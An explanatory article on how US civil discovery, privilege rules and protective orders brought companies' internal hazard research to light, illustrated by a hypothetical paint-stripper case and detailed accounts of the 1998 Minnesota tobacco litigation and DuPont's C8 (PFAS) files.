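# How lawsuits brought concealed corporate hazard research to light, and whether they would reach AI developers

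## How a lawsuit forces a company to open its files

Discovery is the stage of a United States lawsuit, after the plaintiff has sued and before any trial, in which each side must give the other relevant documents, data and testimony. The lawyers do most of the work, and the judge steps in when they disagree. A company must hand over even papers that hurt its own case, so discovery has been one of the main ways outsiders have learned about hazard research, meaning a firm's own studies, tests, data analyses or memos about harm its product may cause. Makers of cigarettes, PFAS (industrial chemicals that barely break down in nature), the painkillers Vioxx and OxyContin, the weedkiller Roundup and social media all had such research in their files when people sued them. Artificial intelligence developers now face lawsuits under the same rules.

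Internal documents also get out by other routes. In a leak, an insider chooses what to copy and passes it on without permission. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing to an authority or to the public, often with some legal protection against retaliation, but can report only what they happened to see. Regulators can subpoena a company's papers (issue a demand that a court can enforce) without suing first, but much of what they collect stays in the agency's files. Public-records requests, under laws such as the Freedom of Information Act, yield a company's internal memo only if a government agency already has a copy, and even then an exemption for trade secrets may apply. In discovery, an opponent with money at stake writes the list of what to look for, a judge can enforce it, and the people who wrote the documents have to answer questions under oath. One route can also lead to another, since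 a leaked page may give a plaintiff the facts to start a lawsuit.

Lawsuits force companies to open their files mainly in the United States. *Discovery Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a book chapter, quotes a description of the American procedure as a "striking and imaginative departure from tradition". In much of continental Europe, judges rather than lawyers direct the gathering of evidence, and a party who wants a document usually has to identify it fairly exactly. English courts order more disclosure, but they seldom let lawyers question the other side's witnesses before trial. American discovery rules can also apply to foreign companies. In the *Aérospatiale* case of 1987, the US Supreme Court let American judges apply them to French aircraft makers, despite a treaty on gathering evidence abroad.

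Rules 26 to 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern discovery in federal court. The University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* reprints them in a 2026 edition. State courts have their own rules, many of them similar to the federal ones.

### Getting past the courthouse door

In a hypothetical case, a toxicologist at a company that makes paint stripper writes her manager a two-page memo saying that rats that breathed the fumes for six months had liver damage and that she would like to run a longer study. The manager replies that there is no budget. Ten years later, a house painter who has liver failure and has never heard of the toxicologist sues the company.

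His lawyer begins with a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Rule 8, in the University of Iowa's *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*, requires only a short and plain statement showing that he has a claim. If he alleges fraud, he must describe the circumstances in detail, but Rule 9(b) lets him allege in general terms that the company knew. Rule 11 lets his lawyer include factual claims that still lack evidence, if the lawyer identifies them as such and discovery will probably supply the evidence.

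The painter cannot look in the company's files before suing. Rule 27 allows testimony before a lawsuit, but the person who asks for it must name each witness and state the expected substance of the testimony. The rule is meant to preserve testimony, such as that of a dying witness. Someone who does not know what the company knew can hardly fill in the petition.

The company has 21 days to answer the complaint or file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the painter would have no case even if all his facts were true. The judge decides the motion under the standard from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). The judge takes the factual allegations as true, ignores bare legal conclusions, and asks whether what remains makes the claim plausible. The Court wrote, in a passage reprinted in the *Iqbal Part IV.A casebook supplement*, that a plaintiff who has only conclusions cannot "unlock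 the doors of discovery". In an antitrust case two years earlier, it had cited the enormous cost of discovery as a reason to demand more of complaints.

The memo is the best evidence that the company knew, but the painter has to make the company's knowledge plausible without it. He will rely on published studies, agency records, former employees who talk, or documents from someone else's earlier lawsuit. If the judge finds these too thin and dismisses the case, the company keeps the memo on its server without having had to search any email. Many judges also delay discovery while they consider a motion to dismiss, though the federal rules do not require them to.

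Meanwhile, the memo must be preserved. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has a duty to keep relevant records, and its lawyers normally send out a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting them. At this point, the company alone decides whether to keep them. A judge can later punish it for losing data it should have kept, but there may be nothing to punish if the email system deleted the toxicologist's message years before anyone thought of suing.

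### What the company must hand over

Under Rule 26, neither side may normally demand anything from the other until the lawyers have met to plan discovery. They must discuss how to preserve evidence, and they send the judge a written plan. Soon afterwards, each side makes its first disclosures without waiting for a request, but it has to include only the documents it may use to support its own claims or defenses. The paint-stripper company therefore does not yet have to hand over the memo or the rat study, since it does not plan to use them in its defense.

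So the painter's lawyers must ask for the files. Rule 34 lets them request documents by category, such as all documents since 2005 about the product's effects on the liver in people or animals, as long as they describe each category with "reasonable particularity". They can also request data, recordings and physical objects, and ask to test or sample the objects. The company has 30 days to respond in writing. If it objects, it must give specific reasons and say whether it is withholding anything because of the objection.

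Rule 26(b)(1) sets the test for what it owes. A party may obtain any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. On proportionality the judge considers:

- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount of money in dispute
- each side's access to the relevant information
- each side's resources
- how much the discovery would help to resolve the issues
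- whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit

A document can meet this test even if a jury could never see it.

The memo is plainly relevant, since it shows what the company knew and when, and producing two pages would cost almost nothing. But no one on the painter's side knows it exists, so the argument over proportionality will be about how much the company must search. The company's lawyers will say that reading ten years of email from forty employees costs too much, and will offer to search the email of twelve employees for a short list of terms. The painter's lawyers will reply that the company holds all the information and their client has none, which is one of the factors the judge must weigh. If the two sides agree on a list of employees that leaves out the toxicologist, the memo will never turn up, and no one will have broken a rule. The company can also decline to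 search sources that it identifies as too costly to reach, such as old backup tapes, unless the judge finds good cause to order the search.

A broader discovery test applied in many of the older cases. Until December 2015, a party could also demand information that was "reasonably calculated to lead to the discovery of admissible evidence". The law firm Snell & Wilmer (2015) expected the removal of that phrase to do much to limit overly broad requests. Klonoff recalls in *Application of the New "Proportionality" Discovery Rule in Class Actions* that plaintiffs' lawyers panicked over the new rule and defense lawyers were euphoric, but his subtitle calls it "Much Ado About Nothing". His paper is about class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, so it doesn't prove that the change made no difference in other cases.

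The company's own lawyers search its files, and the other side mostly has to trust them. Their signature, which certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry, helps keep them honest. So does the threat of a motion to compel, in which the painter's lawyers ask the judge to order a proper answer. The court treats an evasive answer as a failure to answer, and the loser of the motion usually pays the winner's costs. If the company then disobeys the order, the judge can treat the disputed facts as proved, hold the company in contempt or enter judgment against it. These checks work best when the painter's lawyers have some reason to suspect that a document is missing.

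### The lawyers' exceptions

A company that finds the memo in its search can still withhold it if it is privileged. Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. Judges developed the privilege, and the federal discovery rules rely on it without defining it. A toxicologist's report to her manager does not qualify, and copying a company lawyer on it does not by itself change that. If the lawyer had asked her for the results to advise the company on its liability, her reply would probably qualify. Even then, the privilege would cover her reply but not the facts in it, so the painter's lawyers could still ask her under oath what happened to the rats.

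Work-product protection is separate from privilege and weaker. It covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Under Rule 26(b)(3), the other side can obtain them if it shows a substantial need and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship, though the judge must still shield the lawyers' own opinions and theories. The memo does not qualify, because nobody expected a lawsuit when the toxicologist wrote it. But if the company's lawyers commission a new rat study after the painter sues, and the scientist who runs it will not testify, the painter's lawyers generally need "exceptional circumstances" to learn what the scientist found. This gives a company a reason to run awkward research through its lawyers, and a judge may have to decide whether that research was really legal work.

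Under the crime-fraud exception, privilege fails when a client uses the lawyer's help to further a crime or fraud. If the company had its lawyer draft a letter assuring a regulator that no animal studies existed, the emails behind that letter would lose their protection. A client who admits to a past fraud and asks for a defense keeps the privilege. The painter's lawyers must point to signs of fraud in documents they have not read. If they offer enough evidence from other sources, the judge can read the emails in private and decide whether the exception applies.

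To claim privilege or work-product protection, the company has to list what it is withholding in a privilege log and describe each item well enough for the other side to assess the claim. If an entry is vague, such as "email regarding product issues", the painter's side may never learn more about the document. Rule changes by the U.S. Supreme Court (2025), which took effect in December 2025, require the two sides to include in their discovery plan their views and proposals on how and when to describe what they withhold. CABA (2025) describes early discussion of privilege logs as a key purpose of the change. Berman (2026), in *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26*, quotes the drafting committee's advice that companies produce documents in batches and describe withheld ones as they go, so that disputes reach the judge sooner. Timing matters because a log that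 arrives after the witnesses have testified is not much use for questioning them.

### Production and testimony

The company now produces the memo, meaning it gives a copy to the painter's lawyers. It will almost certainly have asked first for a protective order, a court order limiting who may see documents from discovery and how they may use them. The judge needs "good cause" to grant one, and Rule 26(c) expressly allows an order to protect confidential research such as the rat study. Often the two sides draft the order together, because the painter's lawyers get their documents faster if the company isn't fighting over each one. The company can also take the memo back temporarily by notifying the painter's lawyers that it is privileged. They must then return it, destroy it or lock it away, and may not use it until the claim is resolved.

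Lawyers then take depositions, questioning witnesses under oath before trial. Each side can take ten without special permission, and each lasts at most one day of seven hours. The painter's lawyers can show the toxicologist the memo and ask who read it, what the manager told her and whether anyone ever ran the longer study. They can also make the company choose someone to testify on its behalf about a subject. The toxicologist's lawyer may object to a question, but she must still answer unless the lawyer is protecting a privilege, enforcing a limit the judge has set or asking the judge to stop or limit the deposition. Her answers make it much harder for the company to dismiss the memo as a stray remark by a junior employee.

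The painter is unlikely to be the only person suing. When many similar cases are pending in federal courts around the country, a panel of judges can send them to one judge for shared pretrial work, including discovery. Congress created this process, called multidistrict litigation (MDL), in 1968. According to HSF Kramer's *New mass tort procedural rules have taken effect* (2025), MDLs now cover more than half of all pending civil cases in federal court. In an MDL, the company can produce its files once for thousands of plaintiffs, who share the cost of reading them. The judge's ruling on the memo also affects all of them, so if the judge rules that it is privileged, none of them can get it. The judge may then hold a bellwether trial, a trial of one or a few cases chosen to show how the rest might end.

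### Produced is not yet public

By now the painter's lawyers have read the memo and the toxicologist has explained it under oath, but no reporter has heard of it. Discovery does not ordinarily put such a document on the court's public file. Rule 5(d), in the University of Iowa's *Title II. Commencing an Action; Service of Process, Pleadings, Motions, and Orders*, bars the parties from filing their depositions, requests and responses until they use them in the case or the judge orders them filed. Before 2000, parties had to file discovery papers unless the court excused them, according to the committee note to Minnesota's federal *Local Rule LR 26.4*.

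Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Filing Discovery* (2020), discovery material enters the court file only when a party attaches it to a motion or a reply to one, or uses it at a trial or hearing. Even then, the file may contain only part of the material. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee's *Filing of Discovery Documents* limits filings to excerpts that bear directly on the question before the judge.

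The memo will most likely reach the court when the company asks the judge to end the case without a trial, arguing that there is no evidence it knew of any danger. The painter's lawyers attach the two-page memo to their reply. Because of the protective order, they will probably have to ask to file it under seal, which keeps it out of the public record. The judge decides whether to allow that and can unseal the filing later, perhaps at a newspaper's request.

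If that fails, the memo can still become public at trial. The painter's lawyers must list it among their exhibits at least 30 days beforehand, the company has 14 days to object, and the judge decides whether the jury may see it. Once a lawyer reads it aloud in open court, reporters can publish it. But the company can offer to settle at any time before then. If the painter accepts, even a week before trial, the protective order may still forbid his lawyers to tell anyone what the toxicologist found.

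## Cigarettes: the Minnesota trial of 1998

In August 1994 the State of Minnesota and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, sued the big American cigarette makers, the British group BAT and the industry's two trade bodies. Unlike the house painter, the plaintiffs had a fair idea of what was in the companies' files, because smokers had been suing for forty years and a few thousand pages from one company had just leaked. The plaintiffs' lawyers sought the rest and obtained about 35 million pages. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton 1999) describes how they did it. Its three authors were among those lawyers and wrote as advocates, but they cite court orders and company documents at nearly every step.

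According to the Associated Press, the plaintiffs sought $1.77 billion that they had spent treating smoking-related illness, plus punitive damages, alleging that the industry had concealed the dangers of smoking for decades. When an individual smoker sued, the case tended to depend on whether cigarettes had caused the smoker's cancer and whether the smoker had known the risk and smoked anyway. Minnesota relied partly on consumer-protection statutes, which did not require it to prove that anyone had believed the companies' statements. Its case therefore depended on what the companies knew and what they told the public, so almost anything they had written about smoking and health was relevant.

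### What forty years of lawsuits had turned up

Smokers' lawyers obtained virtually no internal documents in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s, according to Walburn's *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (1999). In *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, which went to trial in 1960, the companies won by disputing that cigarettes had caused the smoker's cancer. An appeals court agreed that a manufacturer did not have to insure its customers "against the unknowable". Yet Reynolds had in its files a 1953 survey of other people's research, in which Claude Teague, a company scientist, concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Ciresi and colleagues think that such papers would surely have changed the verdict. That is hard to know, because the plaintiff's side could have cited the same research, although the jury could not learn that a scientist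 inside the company took it seriously.

By the 1980s the companies had begun to argue that everyone knew smoking was risky and that smokers had chosen it freely. In *Cipollone v. Liggett*, a New Jersey case from that decade, a judge for the first time made them release thousands of pages of confidential documents. That case and the other injury suits of the 1980s yielded about 1.7 million pages. In a companion case, *Haines v. Liggett*, Judge H. Lee Sarokin found in 1992 that there was enough evidence of fraud to override the companies' claims of privilege. An appeals court threw out his decision on procedural grounds and took him off the case for writing that the industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation". The next year, after ten years of litigation, the plaintiffs' law firm asked to withdraw because it could no longer afford the case.

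The tobacco companies deliberately made lawsuits expensive for the smokers who sued them. In 1988 a lawyer for Reynolds wrote that the company had won such cases by making the other side spend all its money. The companies resisted even basic requests until a judge ordered them to comply, and they obtained confidentiality orders on the documents they produced, so that one smoker's lawyer could not share them with another.

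The leak came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, BAT's American affiliate. In 1994 he made about 4,000 pages public, and the following year the medical journal JAMA devoted much of an issue to them. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (Glantz and colleagues, 1995) introduced the series of articles, which also drew on documents from Congress and from a former BAT officer. Another article, *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), traced 22 years of the two companies' research and comments on how nicotine acts on the body. Williams could copy only what passed through one law firm, and nearly all of it concerned one group of companies. The documents were still sensational, and many lawyers thought further discovery was unnecessary. Brown & Williamson would go on to produce more than four million pages in Minnesota, compared with 1,350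 in all its lawsuits before 1994.

### A depository and a set of indexes

The companies first offered Minnesota only the documents they had already produced elsewhere, and the plaintiffs refused. When the plaintiffs sent their own requests, the companies' lawyers replied that they did not understand terms such as "smoking and health" and "addictive". The plaintiffs repeatedly had to ask the judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, to order proper answers. Philip Morris eventually produced more than six million pages, compared with about 140,000 in earlier cases. BAT handed over several million, having previously produced none.

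In July 1995 Fitzpatrick ordered the parties to set up a depository within thirty miles of the Minneapolis–St. Paul airport for everything they produced. BAT's documents went to a second one in Guildford, England. A team of senior lawyers read the pages one at a time, including thousands about the beetles that eat tobacco. They copied one or two percent for possible use at trial, and other states suing the industry took over the set. *Tobacco Collections*, an online archive at the University of California, San Francisco, includes the documents the plaintiffs selected, and its curators call them "incriminating". Lawyers chose these documents to win a case, so they are a poor guide to what a typical company memo looked like.

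The plaintiffs' lawyers needed a way to find relevant documents, and the companies already had indexes. After *Cipollone*, the companies' lawyers had started to index every document about smoking and health, and Reynolds said its own indexing had cost $90 million. The companies at first claimed they had no indexes they were required to hand over. Then they argued that the indexes were protected as work product because lawyers had made them for use in lawsuits.

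Fitzpatrick read samples in private and ruled that the companies could withhold whatever in the indexes revealed a lawyer's thinking, such as notes on a document's subject, but had to hand over plain facts, such as each document's number, date, author, recipients and title. He reasoned that the plaintiffs could not reasonably have built their own index. Everyone then expected about nine million pages, which five lawyers would have needed nine years to read at one page a minute, twelve hours a day, five days a week. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court and lost. The dispute took sixteen months and eight orders from Fitzpatrick, but the plaintiffs could now see which documents existed and request specific ones.

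The plaintiffs also had to obtain files held abroad. Philip Morris did some of its most important health research through foreign subsidiaries, including a laboratory in Cologne. A senior officer of the company had described the city as a place to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country". Philip Morris argued that it did not have to search its affiliates' files. In March 1997 Fitzpatrick called this "an egregious attempt to hide information" and ordered the company to search them.

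American Tobacco, which Brown & Williamson had bought in 1995, never fully obeyed the judge's orders to produce its research. He fined the two companies $100,000 and later another $400,000, but nobody on the plaintiffs' side ever saw the missing research. He told the jurors that they could assume it would have hurt the companies' case.

### Were the scientists working for the lawyers?

The companies withheld more than 230,000 documents as privileged. Reynolds claimed privilege for over 19,000 documents about scientific research on smoking and health, roughly 40 percent of its claims. In the privilege log, its lawyers described the subject of more than 6,800 documents only with phrases such as "scientific research" or "smoking and health issues". In late 1996 the plaintiffs argued that the companies should lose their privilege because of such poor descriptions. Fitzpatrick disagreed, though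 he warned the companies to write better ones.

The companies' defense of these claims had some merit. Smokers had been suing at least one of the major companies continuously since 1954, and regulators and Congress had been pursuing them for nearly as long. The companies argued that they therefore needed lawyers who understood the science, and that the scientists who explained it were acting as the lawyers' consultants. They also said that they had defended themselves jointly. Mark Gehan, a lawyer whom Fitzpatrick appointed as special master (someone who does part of a judge's work and reports back), agreed. His *Report of Special Master* found that they had coordinated their defense since at least 1954 and that no single company could give up the privilege they shared. This mattered because Liggett, the smallest of them, had settled with Minnesota in the spring of 1997 and agreed to open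 its files.

The plaintiffs replied that the research was science, not legal advice, regardless of who had received a copy. They also argued that even if some of the documents were privileged, the crime-fraud exception applied because the companies had used their lawyers to help deceive the public about smoking. As evidence of fraud, they cited the logs and documents from the depositories, and compared the companies' internal papers with their public statements.

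### The Frank Statement and the files

In January 1954, all the leading American cigarette makers except Liggett published an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country. Scientists had recently linked smoking to lung cancer. The companies replied that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They promised to help pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", and to put a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" in charge of a new research committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

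Four years later, three British scientists, at least one of them from BAT, visited the American companies and asked whether people there accepted that smoking caused lung cancer. They reported that everyone they met accepted this, except one man with no formal tie to any company. This is second-hand evidence of private conversations, and the visitors defined "causes" broadly, as any chain of events in which smoking was an indispensable link. But Alan Rodgman, a scientist at Reynolds, reached much the same view on his own. In 1962 he wrote that the evidence against cigarettes was "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". Reynolds told the public in a 1983 advertisement that the question was "an open controversy". In its answers to the Minnesota plaintiffs' questions, the company still denied that science had established a link with any type of cancer.

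An internal memo also contradicted the industry's promise of open research. In 1970 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's public relations arm, advertised that the companies were paying for "totally independent research" and that "the findings are not secret". That year Philip Morris's head of research, Helmut Wakeham, wrote in a memo to the company's president about the research council, "We are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegations" that smoking causes disease.

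Reynolds ran its own animal laboratory, the "mouse house", where mice inhaled cigarette smoke. Early results showed emphysema throughout their lungs. In 1970 the company abruptly shut the laboratory and dismissed 26 scientists. Reynolds told the court it did this for business reasons. But a BAT scientist explained the closure differently in a memo at the time, writing that the heads of the American companies had tacitly agreed not to do biological research in their own laboratories, and that Philip Morris's president had complained to Reynolds's. Gehan cited the memo as part of the evidence that the companies had acted together to suppress research. He later concluded that they had probably agreed to cut back or avoid research on smoking and health. Reynolds had also commissioned an outside report on the closure, which it withheld as privileged.

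In 1988 the Tobacco Institute declared that claims of nicotine addiction "contradict common sense". In 1980 one of its employees had passed on a warning from Shook, Hardy & Bacon, the industry's longtime law firm, that addiction was the most potent weapon a smoker's lawyer could have. "We can't defend continued smoking as free choice if the person was 'addicted'", the employee wrote.

In 1973 Reynolds took apart Marlboro, a Philip Morris brand, to find out why it was selling so well. Ammonia makes smoke less acidic, which leaves more of the nicotine in a "free" form that smokers absorb faster. Reynolds found that Marlboro smoke was less acidic than smoke from its own brands, concluded that Philip Morris had done this deliberately, and began to do the same. At the trial, the industry's witnesses testified that the companies did not manipulate nicotine.

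According to the plaintiffs, the industry's lawyers picked some of the research council's studies as "special projects". If the council's scientific director disliked a proposal, the lawyers could still pay for it as a "lawyers' special project" and then claim privilege over the results. In 1978 the chairman of the council's scientific board joked that the council should change its name to the Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research.

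The companies complained that the plaintiffs had cherry-picked these documents from millions of pages. The plaintiffs had indeed picked the most damaging ones, as was their job. But Gehan noted that the companies neither disputed what the documents contained nor offered others from their own files to show that the selection was misleading.

### One document in six

On May 9, 1997, Fitzpatrick ruled that the plaintiffs had met the threshold for the crime-fraud exception. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents* (1997) reported his caution that he had not concluded anyone had committed a crime or fraud. He reasoned that a manufacturer has a duty to study its product's dangers and warn customers about them, whether or not anyone is suing, and that it cannot escape this duty by sending the results to a lawyer. It also bothered him that the companies used helpful research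 in their advertising but claimed privilege for research that might contradict it.

Fitzpatrick then had to decide who would read the documents. He calculated that 150,000 of them, at five minutes each, would take a lawyer more than six years. The companies wanted a ruling on every document and proposed that the special master begin with about twenty. One of their lawyers told the court "we'll see" about the rest. Fitzpatrick instead had the documents sorted into a dozen categories by subject, such as scientific research, public statements, advertising and children. Gehan would read samples from each category and recommend what to do with the whole category.

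Gehan began with about 2,000 documents from Liggett's files. At a three-day hearing in July 1997, the companies could call as many witnesses as they liked and could have them testify without the plaintiffs' lawyers present. They called one, who testified about two documents. In September Gehan recommended releasing 834 documents, and in December Fitzpatrick agreed. Congress had subpoenaed the same papers, and Representative Thomas Bliley put most of them on the internet.

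Gehan asked whether fraud was more likely than not, a stricter test than that of many courts, which require only some evidence of it. But he defined fraud broadly, to include failing to do proper safety research and failing to warn customers of bad results. The companies argued that the plaintiffs had to prove every element of fraud, including that people had relied on the false statements, and a minority of courts do require that. If other judges adopted Gehan's definition, companies could lose privilege in many ordinary product-safety cases.

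Gehan did not finish with the remaining documents, about 240,000 by AP's count, until February 1998, when the trial was already under way. He drew documents at random and told the companies in advance which ones he would read. They promptly dropped their privilege claims for many of those. He kept these documents in the sample because otherwise the companies could have made their remaining claims look stronger by removing the weakest ones from it.

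He recommended releasing about 39,000 documents from four categories: scientific research, the special projects, public statements, and a group that other courts had already opened or the plaintiffs had singled out. He sided with the companies on most of the other categories, including those on children, advertising, additives and letters between lawyers in tobacco cases. The companies kept about five of every six documents.

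Bob Weber, a lawyer for Reynolds, objected that nobody should lose attorney-client privilege over a document that no judge has read. The objection was fair, since some of the 39,000 documents may well have contained real legal advice and lost their protection because of the category they were in. The method could also err the other way. A damaging study filed under advertising would have stayed secret without Gehan or the plaintiffs knowing.

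Fitzpatrick adopted the recommendations on March 7, 1998, and added that releasing the documents was a fitting penalty for the companies' repeated misuse of privilege. The companies appealed at once. The state court of appeals rejected the appeal on March 17, largely because they had waited too long to challenge the use of categories. Ten days later the Minnesota Supreme Court declined to review the case. It called a line-by-line review "an impossibility", but said it was not deciding whether Fitzpatrick's procedure was proper. On April 6 the US Supreme Court refused to block the release, and the plaintiffs had the documents by the next day.

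### The last month

By then the companies were presenting their defense, so the plaintiffs used the new documents mainly to cross-examine defense witnesses. *STATE'S CASE...more secret docs presented in court* (McCallum, 1998), a Minnesota Public Radio report, described the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Michael Ciresi, introducing one internal memo after another over the defense's objections.

One of the newly released papers was a 1955 report by Rodgman. In the privilege log, Reynolds's lawyers had described it as a report to the legal department that would help it give advice on "a smoking and health issue". The report, titled "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies", contained no legal analysis. It summarized other people's research, including a finding that heavy smokers were about fifty times as likely as nonsmokers to develop lung cancer. Ciresi and colleagues concede that it looks fairly innocuous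 today, but Rodgman wrote it nine years before the surgeon general's report on smoking and lung cancer.

Other documents revealed more about the lawyers' role. In a history of Reynolds's research written by its outside law firm, Teague recalled that the legal department had advised against circulating his 1953 survey. He believed that the general counsel had wanted every copy collected and destroyed. William Dunn, a scientist at Philip Morris, wrote in 1980 that the company's lawyers would probably keep insisting that nicotine research remain "a clandestine effort". The lawyers feared that the Food and Drug Administration might regulate nicotine if the company treated it as a drug.

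The document that drew the most attention was a 1969 memo from Murray Senkus, Reynolds's research director, to the company's legal department about removing research reports from the files. "Once it becomes clear that such action is necessary" to defend present and future lawsuits, he wrote, "we will promptly remove all such reports". He suggested citing misinterpretation of data as the reason, or having the authors rewrite the passages that "appear objectionable". According to AP's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers researchers consulted* (1998), Senkus also wrote that Reynolds invalidated about fifteen reports a year for reasons such as errors and speculation. The memo is good evidence that Reynolds was willing to remove research to protect itself in court, but only weak evidence that it did, since nothing the plaintiffs presented in court that day suggested that anyone had carried out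 the plan.

Outside the courtroom, David Bernick, a lawyer for the companies, said that the plaintiffs were taking the documents out of context. He argued that the companies would hardly have kept these papers if lawyers had been cleansing the files. He also said that an industry under constant attack in court would naturally consult lawyers, and he doubted that anything in the documents would have made a real difference to smokers. His point about the files holds for the papers that survived, but we cannot tell from them whether others had disappeared. In 1986, BAT had discussed how a "spring clean" of loose papers might include destroying some of them.

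The companies settled on May 8, 1998, just before the case went to the jury, so the jury never decided whether they had committed fraud. They agreed to pay the state an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million over five, and to keep the depositories open to the public.

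## PFAS: DuPont, 3M and the West Virginia farmer

Wilbur Tennant, a cattle farmer near Parkersburg, West Virginia, knew only that his cows were dying and that the chemical company DuPont had a landfill next to his farm. Unlike the lawyers who sued the cigarette makers, he did not know which product might be to blame. The chemical behind his lawsuit belongs to the PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a family of more than 12,000 compounds built around bonds between carbon and fluorine. These strong bonds let PFAS repel oil and water and withstand great heat, and they are also why PFAS barely break down.

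In 1951 DuPont began using one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg. People at the plant called the chemical C8, after its eight carbon atoms. DuPont bought PFAS from 3M, a Minnesota company that also made PFOS, a close relative of C8. 3M sold Scotchgard stain repellent and firefighting foam made with PFAS.

### The dying cattle

Tennant's family sold part of its land to DuPont in 1984, and the company turned it into a dump for waste from the plant. *The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee et al., 2009) reports that the family blamed the landfill for their own illnesses and for the deaths of almost 300 cattle. *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare* (Nathaniel Rich, The New York Times, 2016) describes a video in which Tennant filmed a mound of soapy froth in a creek and said he had taken "two dead deer and two dead cattle" from that spot.

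After Parkersburg's lawyers, politicians, journalists and vets had all turned him away, Tennant phoned Robert Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer who had spent eight years defending companies. Rich thinks Bilott might have hung up if Tennant hadn't mentioned the name of Bilott's grandmother. Bilott sued DuPont in federal court in 1999, according to *Corporate Lawyer Who Became DuPont's 'Worst Nightmare'* (Today's General Counsel, 2016).

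Bilott could find no scientific literature about C8, Rich told Delaware Public Media. But he did not need any to sue over a landfill and a herd of dead cattle. In discovery, he obtained DuPont's own files on the chemical, and on March 6, 2001, he sent copies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Tennants settled with DuPont the same year on confidential terms, but the EPA still had the documents.

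### What DuPont knew about C8

Bilott's documents later went to the university archive in San Francisco that also holds the tobacco papers. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) read all 39 documents in the collection, which date from 1961 to 2006. They checked each one for six tactics that earlier researchers had found in other industries, such as suppressing unfavorable research and distorting public debate. A single document could count toward several tactics. They also searched a database of medical papers to see what outsiders could have known, and found 595 publications up to 2002, only 66 of them from before 1980.

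They concluded that the companies had relied more on "the production of silence" than on manufacturing doubt. Cigarette companies, by contrast, had to dispute published research, and very little had been published on C8. Still, 39 papers from the files of one plaintiffs' lawyer are a small and one-sided sample. They are good evidence that DuPont knew particular things by particular dates, but poor evidence of how it usually treated its research.

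In the earliest of these papers, from 1961, DuPont's chief of toxicology, Dorothy Hood, reported that chemicals used to make Teflon enlarged rats' livers even at low doses. She advised workers to handle them "with extreme care". By 1970 the company's Haskell Laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In 1979 the laboratory gave two dogs a single dose of 450 milligrams each, and both died two days later. Yet a 1980 communications memo that DuPont shared with 3M described C8 as having "a lower toxicity, like table salt".

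A short test at a high dose is a poor guide to how tiny amounts affect people over decades, so DuPont could argue that the results in dogs had little bearing on its neighbors' health. That argument weakened as the company learned how long C8 stays in the body. By 1994 it had worked out that the level in human blood takes one and a half to three years to fall by half, so small daily amounts add up.

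DuPont also studied its workers. In 1978 its physician, Y.L. Power, reviewed the medical records of 31 employees who worked with C8 and was "disturbed" to find that 60 percent had borderline high results on liver tests. He did not think the results were clinically significant and noted that 31 people were too few for a valid conclusion. He also found high liver enzymes far more often among people who worked near Teflon production than among other workers. DuPont had two laboratories recheck the tests. The results followed the same trend, but the laboratories defined the normal range differently. DuPont used the more lenient definition and reported internally that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a health problem from the work. This was literally true, but a larger study might have settled the matter, and Gaber and colleagues found that the company did not pursue one.

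The pregnancy findings caused DuPont the most trouble. In 1980 and 1981, while 3M was reporting eye defects in rat fetuses, DuPont surveyed its workers about their pregnancies. Of eight babies, one had eye defects and a single nostril, and another had defects of the eye and tear duct. A third had C8 in its umbilical cord blood. DuPont moved women away from the chemical and presented this as a precaution. In April 1981 it prepared an answer for employees: "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont."

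DuPont could defend that sentence because of the word "caused". Eight births are too few to establish a cause, and a panel of scientists with far more data later found no probable link between C8 and birth defects. But one baby with C8 in its cord blood is enough to show that the chemical can pass from mother to fetus. Federal law requires chemical makers to tell the EPA immediately about evidence of a substantial risk. Until Bilott's documents arrived, the agency had seen such a transfer only in laboratory animals. In 1997 it had asked DuPont, under a waste permit, for all known toxicological information about C8. DuPont's reply a month later left out the 1981 result.

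DuPont also tested the local drinking water. Its own guideline for the community was one part per billion. According to the EPA's December 2005 memo on the case, DuPont understood in 1987 that tap water in homes near the plant exceeded this level, and confirmed it in 1988 and 1991. In a 1991 draft press release about C8 in groundwater, the company wrote that the chemical had "no known toxic or ill health effects in humans at concentration levels detected". Residents of Lubeck, West Virginia, learned that C8 was in their water in 2000, when the local utility wrote to them and passed on DuPont's assurance that its guidelines protected human health. That year Bernard Reilly, an in-house lawyer at DuPont, wrote in an email that the plant had recognized it must "get public first", and added "better late than never".

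### A small fine

In July 2004 the EPA took action against DuPont for failing to report what it knew. The agency credited a lawyer in a class action with bringing it the information (EPA, 2004). That September Bilott sent the agency more data, the blood results of twelve people who lived near the plant. Their C8 levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with a national average of about five. DuPont then handed over 41 boxes of documents. The EPA already had most of what was in them, but it found three unreported rat studies from 1997.

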